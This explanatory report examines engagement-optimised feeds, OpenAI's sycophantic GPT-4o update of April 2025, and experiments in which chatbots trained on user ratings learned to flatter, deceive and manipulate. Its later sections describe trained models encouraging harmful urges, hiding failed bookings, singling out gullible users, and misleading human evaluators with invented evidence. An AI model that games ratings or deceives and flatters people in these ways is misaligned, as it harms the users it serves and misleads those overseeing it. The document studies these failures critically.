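In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat two earlier audits that had found that following a creator influenced the feed most. In January and February 2025, they ran accounts in pairs, a control and one that differed in a single behaviour, such as watching some videos longer, liking them or following their creators. Each pair went through up to four sessions of 250 videos, about a day apart.

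This time, watching had the strongest effect. Watching part of a video made little difference, and watching it twice had only slightly more effect than watching it once. Watching it four times clearly increased the share of videos on the chosen subjects, which included food, games and pets. Likes seemed to broaden the feed at first and then, after about 1,000 videos, narrow it strongly.

The ranking of the three signals is uncertain, though. When Mosnar and colleagues asked TikTok for the data it held on their accounts, the viewing records were almost complete, but most of the likes and follows were missing. The accounts had used TikTok's website, where such actions may not register. The researchers also found that a different measure of similarity between feeds could reverse a conclusion, and they warn that audit findings can go out of date quickly. Their work is stronger evidence that watch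 time alone can steer a feed than that it outweighs everything else. The UCLA and Amnesty International tests rely only on the first claim.

Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, measured how quickly the feed responds. Their accounts looked for videos about gaming, food or both. They rewatched and liked each match and followed its creator. The feed began to shift after an average of 66 videos for gaming and 140 for food. Over the whole run, matching videos made up 67 per cent of the gaming accounts' feeds and 52 per cent of the food accounts'. As that share rose, the variety of hashtags fell.

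Those accounts sent three signals at once, so their results cannot show what lingering does alone. They do show that the feed normally narrows quickly. A sad person's feed can fill up with sad videos even if TikTok does not favour them in particular, because the feed of a person who likes cookery fills up with cookery videos in much the same way.

### Real viewing histories

Records from real users avoid the artificial behaviour of test accounts. For The Washington Post's *TikTok's mental health 'rabbit hole'?*, nearly 900 people in the United States shared viewing histories covering 14.8 million videos. Reporters sorted the videos into topics by keyword. For each topic, they compared the number of related videos among the 50 before a video with the number among the 50 after it. They did this separately for videos the person watched at least 90 per cent of and videos the person skipped.

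Undoing the effect of watching one full video took an average of 1.3 skips for videos about cats or politics and 2.2 for videos about mental health. TikTok called the method incomplete and said it didn't reflect how its recommendations work.

One user, Amy Russell, credited TikTok's videos about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) with leading her to a diagnosis that improved her life. Afterwards, the videos kept appearing even though she scrolled past them without engaging. Laura Edelson, a computer scientist who worked with the Post on a parallel project, suggested that mental health may be hard to remove from a feed because people want to engage with it only sometimes. A feed that adjusts slowly to skips would keep showing such a topic when people don't want it.

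These data are weaker evidence than a controlled audit because a person who finishes a video about anxiety may also search for the subject or like related posts that week, which could explain some of the increase. The Post's topic also included ADHD and autism, so the figure of 2.2 is not specific to people in distress. Still, the histories suggest that the pattern in the audits extends beyond scripted accounts.

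### What Meta found about its own users

A company can link what people saw to how they felt, which few outsiders can do. Reuters' *Instagram shows more 'eating disorder adjacent' content to vulnerable teens* (2025) describes an internal study by Meta, which owns Instagram. During the 2023–24 school year, Meta's researchers asked 1,149 teenagers whether Instagram had made them feel bad about their bodies, then sampled the posts those teenagers had seen over three months. According to the Oman Observer, 223 of them said they often felt this way. Posts that focused on bodies, judged them or touched on disordered eating made up 10.5 per cent of what this group saw, compared with 3.3 per cent for the other teenagers.

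If every teenager counts equally, the average share is about 4.7 per cent. A company that tracked only that average would see a figure close to the share in the majority's feeds but less than half the share in the unhappy group's.

The Taiwanese news site cnyes reports that the same teenagers also saw more posts in Meta's categories of adult themes, risky behaviour, and violence and suffering. These made up 27 per cent of what they saw, nearly twice the share for their peers. Meta's researchers stressed that they had found only a correlation and that some teenagers may have gone looking for such posts. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the study showed the company's commitment to understanding young people's experience, and that Meta would aim to keep what teenagers see in line with a PG-13 film rating.

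Earlier researchers at the company had asked users about their feelings without measuring what they saw. The Wall Street Journal (2021) quoted an internal presentation in which 32 per cent of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. In *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (2021), Facebook denied hiding such findings and pointed to outside surveys in which most teenagers described benefits. The later study is more informative about the feed because it recorded the posts themselves, but it does not isolate watch time, since the accounts a teenager follows also affect what Instagram shows.

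### From test accounts to distressed people

A scripted account lingers on every video that fits its rule, without getting bored, closing the app or talking to a friend as a teenager might. It also leaves out much of what teenagers do. In a survey of users of the Chinese video apps Douyin and Kwai, *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) found that 55 to 70 per cent of teenagers liked videos and 38 to 51 per cent followed accounts. The paper also warns that platforms easily spot crude artificial accounts and that such accounts produce unrepresentative data. TikTok suspended one account during the UCLA audit and banned 20 during or after the work by Mosnar and colleagues.

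These limits affect the five possible shared features unevenly. Evidence about the platform gives good support to the claim that one signal can have several causes. Accounts that lingered received the same volume of mental-health videos whether they had asked for help or expressed despair, so the one clue about why they were watching had little effect on the feed. But the accounts had no motives of their own, so evidence about motives comes from people such as Luis, a student in Manila with bipolar disorder. He told Amnesty International that a video could catch his attention "even if you don't like it" and then return more often, and that sad videos kept coming after his low periods had passed.

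Audits likewise establish only half of the feedback loop between a video feed and its viewer. They show that longer viewing brings more videos of the same kind, but they cannot show that sad videos make a person sadder and more likely to linger. The audits use scripts in place of people, and a script responds to the hundredth sad video exactly as it did to the first.

These audits also cannot show whether the failure falls on a minority of users while averages look healthy, because researchers create only the accounts they want to study. Meta's figures come closer to showing this, but a fifth of the sample is a large minority, and the study did not examine how the company judged its feed.

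The delay between signal and harm is also untested. The UCLA audit lasted a week and Amnesty International's first audit lasted ten days, and both measured exposure, not injury. Claims that such exposure has injured people rest on other evidence, including the inquest into the death of British teenager Molly Russell and lawsuits against the platforms.

An outside audit also cannot reveal whether TikTok uses watch time both to train its feed and to decide whether a new version is better, because that would require access to the company's own tests. According to the press account, an internal document lists retention and time spent as priorities. This makes such an overlap plausible, but the account does not describe how TikTok approves a change.

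## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

There is a fuller record of the failed ChatGPT update of April 2025 than audits could provide of TikTok's feed. OpenAI published two accounts of the failure, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for The New York Times. The update changed GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model since May 2024.

### From release to rollback

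OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Staff monitored usage and feedback over the weekend and by Sunday had concluded that the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives along with a user's messages. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

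OpenAI says that the updated model flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) includes a report that ChatGPT endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a person posing as someone with an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for encouragement and received it. These examples don't show how often the model gave such responses.

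People at first suspected the system prompt. Willison (2025) compared its wording before and after the Sunday-night change, in which OpenAI replaced instructions to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe" with instructions to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI wrote that the original prompt had unintended effects. But Willison adds that OpenAI later ruled out the "vibe" instruction as the cause, and that other observers believed it had been there for much longer. The new wording was a stopgap while the company restored the earlier model.

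### What changed in training

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short post of 29 April, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully allowed for how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. Its longer post of 2 May attributed the problem to several changes combined in the update, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that, together, the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". It added that user feedback can favour agreeable replies, and so probably amplified the shift.

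A new signal can have this effect even if the old one stays in place, because the model learns from their combined score. OpenAI does not say in either post what its primary signal measured or how much weight each signal had.

The company usually tested small changes to training separately and then combined them into one model. It says that each of the April changes had looked beneficial individually, but changes that look beneficial individually can still cause a problem together. Suppose that candid replies score 10 points higher than flattering ones in training, and that three changes reduce this lead by 6, 3 and 3 points. Candid replies would still score higher after any one or two of the changes, but after all three, flattering replies would score higher by 2 points. Separate tests would not reveal this, so someone would have to measure flattery in the finished model.

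OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment". To check it, the company could train versions of the model that each left out one of the changes, then compare how sycophantic they were. Neither post reports such a test. At the end of July 2025, Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes, without technical details, and had not arranged for independent verification. Outsiders would struggle to run the test because they lack the training data and a stable copy of the model. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) points out that OpenAI planned to give developers a dated version with the March 2025 improvements, but the latest dated version of GPT-4o is still from November 2024.

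Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute more of the problem to user ratings. They report that OpenAI's teams examined the components of the update and concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. That fits the company's first post better than its second, in which it attributes the problem to several changes. The evidence that the other changes contributed is weaker. For instance, OpenAI says it has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but has no evidence that it does so broadly. The thumbs reward is therefore the best-supported cause, though its share of the effect is unknown.

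Other user judgements shaped GPT-4o before thumbs ratings did. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), which reprints a Wall Street Journal article by Schechner and colleagues, describes the earlier method. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT asked users to choose between two replies, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on the results. Staff called this LUPO, for "local user preference optimization".

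People who worked on the model told the Journal that early versions trained heavily in this way had improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. Yet one did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. Engineers kept using such signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that relying on them too much could make the model unsafe. If these accounts from anonymous sources are right, the April reward strengthened a pressure to please users that existed before GPT-4o's launch.

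### Why OpenAI released it

Training produced the faulty model, but OpenAI still had to decide whether to release it. Engineers had trained many candidates in slightly different ways, and the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety went on to A/B tests. In those tests, users liked a version that staff called HH best and were most likely to come back to it daily.

The company's other checks were poorly suited to finding HH's fault. OpenAI says the safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, but a sycophantic reply can harm a person who has asked for nothing forbidden. The company also tested how models answered questions on subjects such as suicide and health, but it had no release test for sycophancy. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance and the tendency to mirror users, but that work was not yet part of the release process. The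 omission is hard to excuse on technical grounds, since OpenAI's own Model Spec discouraged sycophancy and, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out, its competitor Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022.

OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried out new versions in what the company calls a "vibe check". A member of the team told the Times that the team had said HH felt off. The model was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI's post gives a milder account, in which some testers felt that the model was slightly off but were more concerned about its tone and style, and sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing.

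The two accounts are partly compatible if the team discussed sycophancy but didn't record it as a formal test result. The remaining difference matters because OpenAI says managers failed to interpret a vague warning, while the employees say staff had identified the problem by name before the release.

Managers had to weigh a few experts' impressions against good evaluation results and a successful A/B test. They released HH because the people who had tried it liked it, a decision OpenAI now calls "the wrong call". The A/B test measured whether people liked the model and came back, while the experts were judging how it treated them. The managers' choice would be understandable if the numbers had been a more precise measure of what the experts were judging. A larger test would have measured users' approval more precisely, but it still wouldn't have measured how the model treated them.

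The signals involved had different roles, and only some of them served as training rewards:

| Signal | Role in training | Role in choosing a release |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up and thumbs-down | New reward in the April update, according to OpenAI | One of the measures in OpenAI's A/B tests |
| Choices between two replies | Training data for GPT-4o, according to Schechner and colleagues | One of the measures in OpenAI's A/B tests |
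| Daily return | None reported by OpenAI or the Times | A point in HH's favour, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries |

Thumbs ratings appear in both columns, so a good score on them could not serve as an independent check on HH. Return visits could in principle have served as one, because no account describes them as part of the reward. But they also favoured HH, perhaps because praise that earns a thumbs-up also brings people back.

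Neither OpenAI nor the Times compares HH's flattery with that of the candidates it beat. If all the candidates were trained on the same thumbs reward, choosing another might have made little difference. If only some were, the A/B test may have selected the most flattering one.

### Noticed within days, but only in part

Users recognised HH's fault over one weekend. *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a Wall Street Journal article from February 2026 republished under licence by To Vima, describes how they began baiting it. One person asked whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live, and ChatGPT replied that they might be closer to it than they realised. Anyone could try a similar question and post the result.

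Problems with a video feed are rarely so visible, because each person sees a different selection. A journalist who has spent time on cooking videos won't see what a sad teenager sees. HH's flattery was easier to notice because it was directed at people in general, like the policy of validating everyone in the earlier invented example.

It is unclear why people in the A/B test had liked the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the critics as OpenAI's "most vocal users", so many others may have remained content. Flattery may also be pleasant in a single conversation and seem absurd only when people compare notes and find that ChatGPT has called all of them geniuses. An A/B test adds up individual reactions without giving people the chance to compare. This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI has not published data that would test it.

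OpenAI discovered the problem quickly, but the version it restored, which dated from late March and which staff called GG, was also sycophantic. On Sunday 27 April, Altman wrote that "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates had made the model too flattering and annoying (quoted in Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*, 2025). His description covers both GG and HH. Five days later, in its longer post, OpenAI described the restored version as giving "more balanced responses". Both descriptions could be true, since GG may have been better than HH and still too flattering.

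Other evidence places the start of the problem before HH. The Hustle's *Sycophancy is making bots too nice* dates users' complaints about ChatGPT's change of tone to March. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's 'Annoying' Personality Is About to Change, According to CEO Sam Altman* (2025) reproduces a post from 18 April, a week before HH's release, in which a user complained that ChatGPT "literally will validate everything I say". Also in March, Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it.

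OpenAI kept GG, despite a fault it wanted to remove, because GG was better at mathematics, science and coding than the version before it. GG became the default again for hundreds of millions of people, and GPT-4o remained ChatGPT's default model until August. The nearly 50 crises that the Times later counted were spread over a much longer period than the few days that HH was in use.

Public attention thus led OpenAI to remove the most conspicuous version, but a milder one that was harder to mock stayed in place. OpenAI was not yet looking for the people this version might harm most. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its investigators searched conversations for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, but not for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

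### A safer model and a growth target

OpenAI promised in May 2025 to treat problems of behaviour, including personality, as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. In its first post it had also promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction, but it did not say how it would measure this. It could ask people months later whether ChatGPT had helped them, or it could count how many were still using it. With the second method, it would again be measuring return visits.

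On 4 August, OpenAI said that it had changed how it used feedback and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness, beyond whether a person liked an answer at the time. It also said that less time spent in ChatGPT was often a sign that the product had worked. But it continued to count return visits, and it presented its commercial interest as the same as the user's, saying that people ChatGPT helped would want more from it and keep subscribing.

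Three days later GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default. OpenAI described the new model as "less effusively agreeable", and outside experts later found it safer in conversations about mental health, but many users found it cold. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts on X that carried the hashtag #Keep4o between 6 and 14 August. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or something similar, and 13 per cent described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. About 6 per cent did both.

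The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they can't show how common such feelings were among ChatGPT's users, but they do show that people protested for several reasons. Some described losing a friend, and others described losing a working method they had spent months refining. Many objected to having no say. Lai found that posts complaining explicitly about the loss of choice were more likely to be framed as demands for users' rights, although the data cannot establish that one caused the other. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

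By October OpenAI was worried that ChatGPT was not warm enough, rather than too warm. In the spring it had declared a "code orange" over sycophancy, which meant that staff should give the problem priority. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared another because of "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". He told staff that the new, safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to the memo that set the 5 per cent growth target. Earlier that month Altman had said that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". The company later let customers choose a friendlier personality.

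The target doesn't prove that OpenAI again trained ChatGPT to flatter people. Faster answers or better features can also attract users, and Fidji Simo, who led OpenAI's products, was pushing for greater speed and for helping users discover existing features. But in December Altman called for "better use of user signals", the kind of data behind the earlier trouble. In the article that Low reprints, Altman gave topping LM Arena as an example of what he wanted. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company balances user feedback with expert review, several safety systems and extensive testing to make ChatGPT warmer without making it too agreeable.

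According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026), ChatGPT missed a separate target of reaching one billion weekly users by the end of 2025.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026) that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said newer models now offered the warmth and support for creative work that people had asked for, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. According to the announcement, business, enterprise and education customers kept it in their customised chatbots until 3 April.

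People briefed on the decision gave the Journal another reason. Officials had said in internal meetings that they found GPT-4o's potential for harm hard to contain and preferred to move people to safer models. Altman had publicly acknowledged the conflict in October, saying that some users loved GPT-4o and that it was "causing some users harm that they really didn't want".

The 0.1 per cent figure may have understated demand for GPT-4o. It was a percentage of all ChatGPT users, but only people paying at least $20 a month could use the model, and they had to select it from a menu for every new chat. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, put the number of remaining users at about 100,000, based on an estimate of 100 million daily users. The Journal said it could be hundreds of thousands.

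Some of them protested fiercely, and more than 20,000 people signed petitions. To Vima describes Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona who said that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt and helped him repair his relationship with his parents. The warmth that worried OpenAI may also have helped people like him, though no one can know whether a less flattering model would have helped him too.

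Observers disagree about what such loyalty means. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) draws on research on companion chatbots to interpret the protest as grief over a lost attachment, not a reasoned judgement about lost capabilities. It also cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal, which would make the attachment itself a safety concern. Wu, who collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026, finds a wider set of reasons, including judgements about whether the replacements were adequate. A person can be attached to a chatbot and also be right that its successor does a particular job worse.

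### Does coming back show that ChatGPT is useful?

OpenAI defends counting returns on the grounds that people come back because ChatGPT is useful, and the argument has some force. By the time people return, they may have found out whether the advice worked, and they could easily have gone to a rival chatbot instead. Counting returns also gives a company less reason to drag out conversations than measuring session length does. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, people who foresee that a visit will leave them worse off stop opening the app, so a decision to return is better evidence of benefit than a long session.

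But HH is a counterexample from OpenAI's own records. People in the A/B test were more likely to return to it daily, and the company withdrew it within a week because of how it behaved. The test may have been too short to show people tiring of HH's flattery and leaving, but GPT-4o stayed popular for much longer. People who worked on GPT-4o credited it with large increases in daily users during 2024 and 2025, and one described the effect as a "wow" bump. Much of that growth may have come from GPT-4o's real usefulness for ordinary tasks, but the number of daily users doesn't measure how much.

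Heavy use isn't a reliable sign of benefit either. OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied the wellbeing of ChatGPT users and found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that the use harmed them, because unhappy people may turn to a chatbot more often.

The count is also too coarse to reveal problems in a small group. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people. If they all left, the weekly total would fall by only 0.15 per cent. If they all became more dependent and used ChatGPT every day, the daily total would rise only slightly. Ordinary changes in other users' habits could hide either effect.

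Return visits can even favour the wrong kind of help. One of OpenAI's examples of a good use of ChatGPT is a person who wants to understand their lab results and then knows what to ask their doctor. If the explanation is clear, that person may have no reason to come back the next day, whereas someone who relies on ChatGPT for reassurance has a reason to return every day, especially if the reassurance never lasts.

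## Training experiments with simulated users

Outsiders cannot isolate the effect of OpenAI's thumbs reward on ChatGPT, but they can train a small, openly available model on users' ratings alone and see how it changes. Williams and colleagues appear to have been the first to show in a controlled experiment that such training can make a chatbot manipulate and deceive the people who rate it. They call this feedback gaming, meaning winning good ratings by influencing the rater instead of serving them.

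Most of the experiments began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. It had already been through safety training and at the start behaved well in nearly all the test conversations. A second language model played the users, so no real person rated Llama's replies.

### The training loop

Each round of training had four steps:

1. The chatbot held conversations that started from 160 different situations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic, had written about 130,000 of these openings in advance, so the chatbot never met the same one twice.
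2. The simulated user rated each reply from 1 to 10. In conversations with more than one reply, the researchers averaged the ratings.
3. The researchers kept the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as positive examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as negative ones. These stood in for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the rest played no part in training.
4. An update made the chatbot more likely to write replies like the positive examples and less likely to write replies like the negative ones. The updated chatbot then held the next round of conversations.

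Training continued until the ratings stopped rising. Williams and colleagues then examined the version with the highest ratings, since a developer would probably choose that one.

The update in the fourth step used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, or KTO. KTO needs only single replies labelled good or bad, as in thumbs ratings, not comparisons between replies. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, named the method after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point.

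KTO compares the model in training with a fixed reference copy. For each labelled reply, it calculates *r*, the logarithm of how many times likelier the model is to write that reply than the reference copy is. The reference point, *z*, is an estimate of how far the model's replies in general have moved away from the copy's. The value of a reply is then:

- for a reply labelled good: σ(β(*r* − *z*))
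- for a reply labelled bad: σ(β(*z* − *r*))

Here σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how quickly the value levels off. Training adjusts the model to raise these values. With β at 0.1, the setting Williams and colleagues used, a good reply has a value of 0.5 when *r* equals *z*, 0.73 when *r* is 10 points above *z*, and 0.95 when it is 30 points above. The first 10 points add about as much as the next 20, so training soon has little further effect on replies the model has already learned.

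If the model makes a good reply more likely by changing how it writes in general, the reference point *z* also rises and cancels much of the gain. The model gains more by learning what distinguishes the replies that users rated highly. When users give high ratings to replies that encourage a bad plan, the encouragement may be what distinguishes those replies.

### Four settings

Williams and colleagues built four kinds of conversation in which they expected user ratings to reward the wrong thing.

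| Setting | What the user wants | What earns a good rating | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | Help with a problem such as gambling, drinking or anger | Support for the harmful urge | Encourage the urge and leave out its consequences |
| Booking-assistance | A flight, hotel room, restaurant table or event ticket, when the booking tool has failed | No mention of the error, which the user cannot see | Claim success, discourage the booking, or carry on as if nothing had failed |
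| Action-advice | Advice on a first risky step, such as trying smoking or neglecting medication | A good mood after taking the risk | Play down the drawbacks so that the user takes the risk |
| Political-questions | An opinion on a disputed subject | Agreement with the user | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then grew more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a simulated pharmacist with a gambling habit wondered whether she could take medicine from work, sell it and replace it after a win. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and told her she was only borrowing.

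The speed surprised the researchers because the method did not deliberately search for harmful replies. The chatbot had to produce a slightly more indulgent reply by chance before that reply could receive a higher rating. But selecting the best-rated replies in each round made the next round's replies a little more indulgent on average.

The researchers also asked one trained chatbot to write out its reasoning before it answered. They gave it two versions of Pedro, a simulated restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days and was struggling to stay awake at work. Both versions sent the same message, but one profile described Pedro as overly dependent on the chatbot's guidance, and the other described him as willing to explore different ways of managing stress. The chatbot urged the dependent Pedro to take a small dose to get through the week, and helped the other Pedro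 plan how to manage without the drug.

In such cases, the model nearly always justified the harmful advice in its written reasoning as good for the user. Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" (RL is reinforcement learning). They caution that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches an answer. They had also used an unusually insistent prompt to make the model explain its motives. The different advice to the two Pedros is firmer evidence because it doesn't depend on the model's explanations being accurate.

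### When 2 per cent of users are gameable

In the first round of experiments, every simulated user was gameable and rewarded harmful replies. That is plausible for a booking error that users can't see, but not for therapy, where many people would value an uncomfortable truth. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of gameable users, who rated encouragement highly, and others who rewarded sound advice.

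The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the gameable users and to behave properly with everyone else. It did so even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, and the effect showed little sign of weakening as their share fell. As in the earlier invented example, treating the two groups differently earned more approval than treating everyone alike.

Such targeting requires the two groups to differ in what they write or in what the chatbot knows about them. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that when people disagree about two replies to the same prompt, KTO's default settings favour the reply that the majority prefers. A small minority's preference would therefore tend to lose out when both groups send the same prompt. But if the minority's prompts are recognisably different, the model can learn to answer them differently, and the majority's ratings do little to correct that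 behaviour.

The experiment made the difference easy to recognise. Each prompt included notes about the user, as if from a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. For gameable users, the researchers had told Claude to include a trait implying that the person was gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot and easily convinced. An obvious objection is that this hands the model the answer. An appendix reports four further tests without that description:

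- In the first, there were no notes, but the user's message made it fairly clear which group they belonged to. The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than with the notes.
- In the second, the messages gave only faint clues. The chatbot struggled to tell the groups apart after one message but managed easily in a two-turn conversation.
- In the third, both groups began with identical messages, so the chatbot had to work out who was gameable as it went along. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and, by mistake, in 20 per cent of those with others.
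- In the fourth, the only clue was a liking for red or blue, as when a user's notes mentioned a lucky red armband. The chatbot learned that fans of red were gameable, and again did so faster than with the original notes.

The researchers suspect that describing a user as gullible had slowed the learning by making a safety-trained model more careful. Their tests answer the objection that the model relied on that description, but they don't extend the 2 per cent result, because half the users in these tests were gameable. With that many gameable users, a model can do well by guessing. With the approval rates in the earlier invented example, a model that expected only 2 per cent would need a clue about seven times as common among gameable users for validation to increase its approval. Clear notes provide such a clue, but faint hints in a single message might not.

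*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) shows that a few users' votes can change how a shared model answers everyone.

### Attempted repairs

Williams and colleagues first tried continuing safety training by mixing examples from two public datasets of safe and unsafe replies into each round. Harmful behaviour in the therapy setting barely declined, even when these examples made up 75 per cent of the training data. The examples didn't include the users and situations in which harmful advice earned good ratings, which may explain why they had so little effect.

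The second fix used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to read the conversations and reject those it judged harmful before training, regardless of what the user had thought of them. The researchers tried guiding it with a general instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point scale of harm. They also tried using rejected conversations as negative examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was best in every case, and combining the better versions did not reliably combine their benefits.

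In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The chatbot instead learned to talk people out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about their plans. This avoided both the bad rating and the filter. It may also be harder to catch than a false confirmation, which travellers discover when they arrive and have no reservation. People who were talked out of a trip may never suspect that anything went wrong.

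The filter failed for two reasons. In the booking and action-advice settings, it missed many subtle nudges, even though for bookings the researchers had told it that users could not see the tool's errors and that hiding them was deceptive. In the therapy and political settings, it removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the chatbot learned to behave badly from the remaining borderline ones. Although each of these might look harmless alone, together they taught the chatbot that more encouragement meant better ratings.

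Standard safety tests often missed the harmful behaviour. One sycophancy test checks whether a model's answer to a quiz question changes when the user offers an opinion. Another checks whether it praises a poem, argument or mathematical solution more when the user says they like it. A third measures toxic language. Even models trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as the original model, and the differences disappeared when only 2 per cent of users were gameable. Adding safety data could improve the scores without removing the harmful behaviour, so a developer who relied on them might wrongly conclude that the added data had fixed the problem.

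Some of the chatbots' behaviour spread beyond the setting they were trained in. For example, a chatbot trained in the action-advice setting also lied about bookings, which it had never done in training. The general tests apparently missed the behaviour because they included nobody like the gameable users, rather than because it was too narrow to detect. Williams and colleagues suggest inspecting conversations like those used in training, where a second model can at least recognise open encouragement of harm. Normally, only the company that trained the chatbot has such conversations.

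### Could the simulated users be the problem?

A chatbot trained against a language model may learn to exploit that model's quirks, which people don't share. *LOGIGEN*, a 2026 paper on training AI agents, calls this "user-simulator hacking". It reports that agents learned to phrase questions in ways that drew favourable responses from a simulated user, so their training scores rose while their real ability at the task declined. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), models learned to win approval from a small judge model with long-winded replies and needless repetition, but the same tricks worked less well on a much stronger judge.

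Williams and colleagues mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct to play the users, so their chatbot may also have exploited some of that model's quirks. They switched to GPT-4o-mini for the action-advice ratings because Llama was not realistic enough. The experiments were also artificial in that the booking tool always failed and users who took a risk in the action-advice setting always had a good experience.

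The researchers reply that they wanted to show what could happen, not how often it does, and that their results matter if even a small fraction of real people give such ratings. This argument is persuasive, but only up to a point. The experiment largely assumes that some users will reward harmful replies, since the researchers instructed the simulated users to do so. It tests whether a safety-trained model will learn to supply those replies and single out the people who want them. The model did both, but the experiment doesn't show how many real users resemble the gameable ones.

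The researchers didn't test their chatbot on real people because repeated rounds of deployment would have been expensive and, in these settings, possibly unethical. They cite a concurrent study with human evaluators as support.

### Human evaluators misled after training

That study is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a model on people's judgements of its replies. Wen and colleagues used two tasks with definite right answers, so they could compare what people approved of with what was correct.

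In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, the model wrote a short program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements, and neither knew whether an output came from the model before or after training.

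The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, using a reward model that had learned either from people's judgements of similar arguments or from votes on Chatbot Arena, a comparison site now called LM Arena. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. They chose this rule after a trial in which evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

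After training, people approved of more outputs, but the outputs were barely more accurate. The table also gives the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
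| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

When defending a wrong answer, the trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and was less likely to contradict itself. The programming model wrote more tangled code, which led evaluators to rely on their own tests, and its faulty programs could pass all of them. It had not trained on those tests, so it had learned to pass the kind of check people tend to make.

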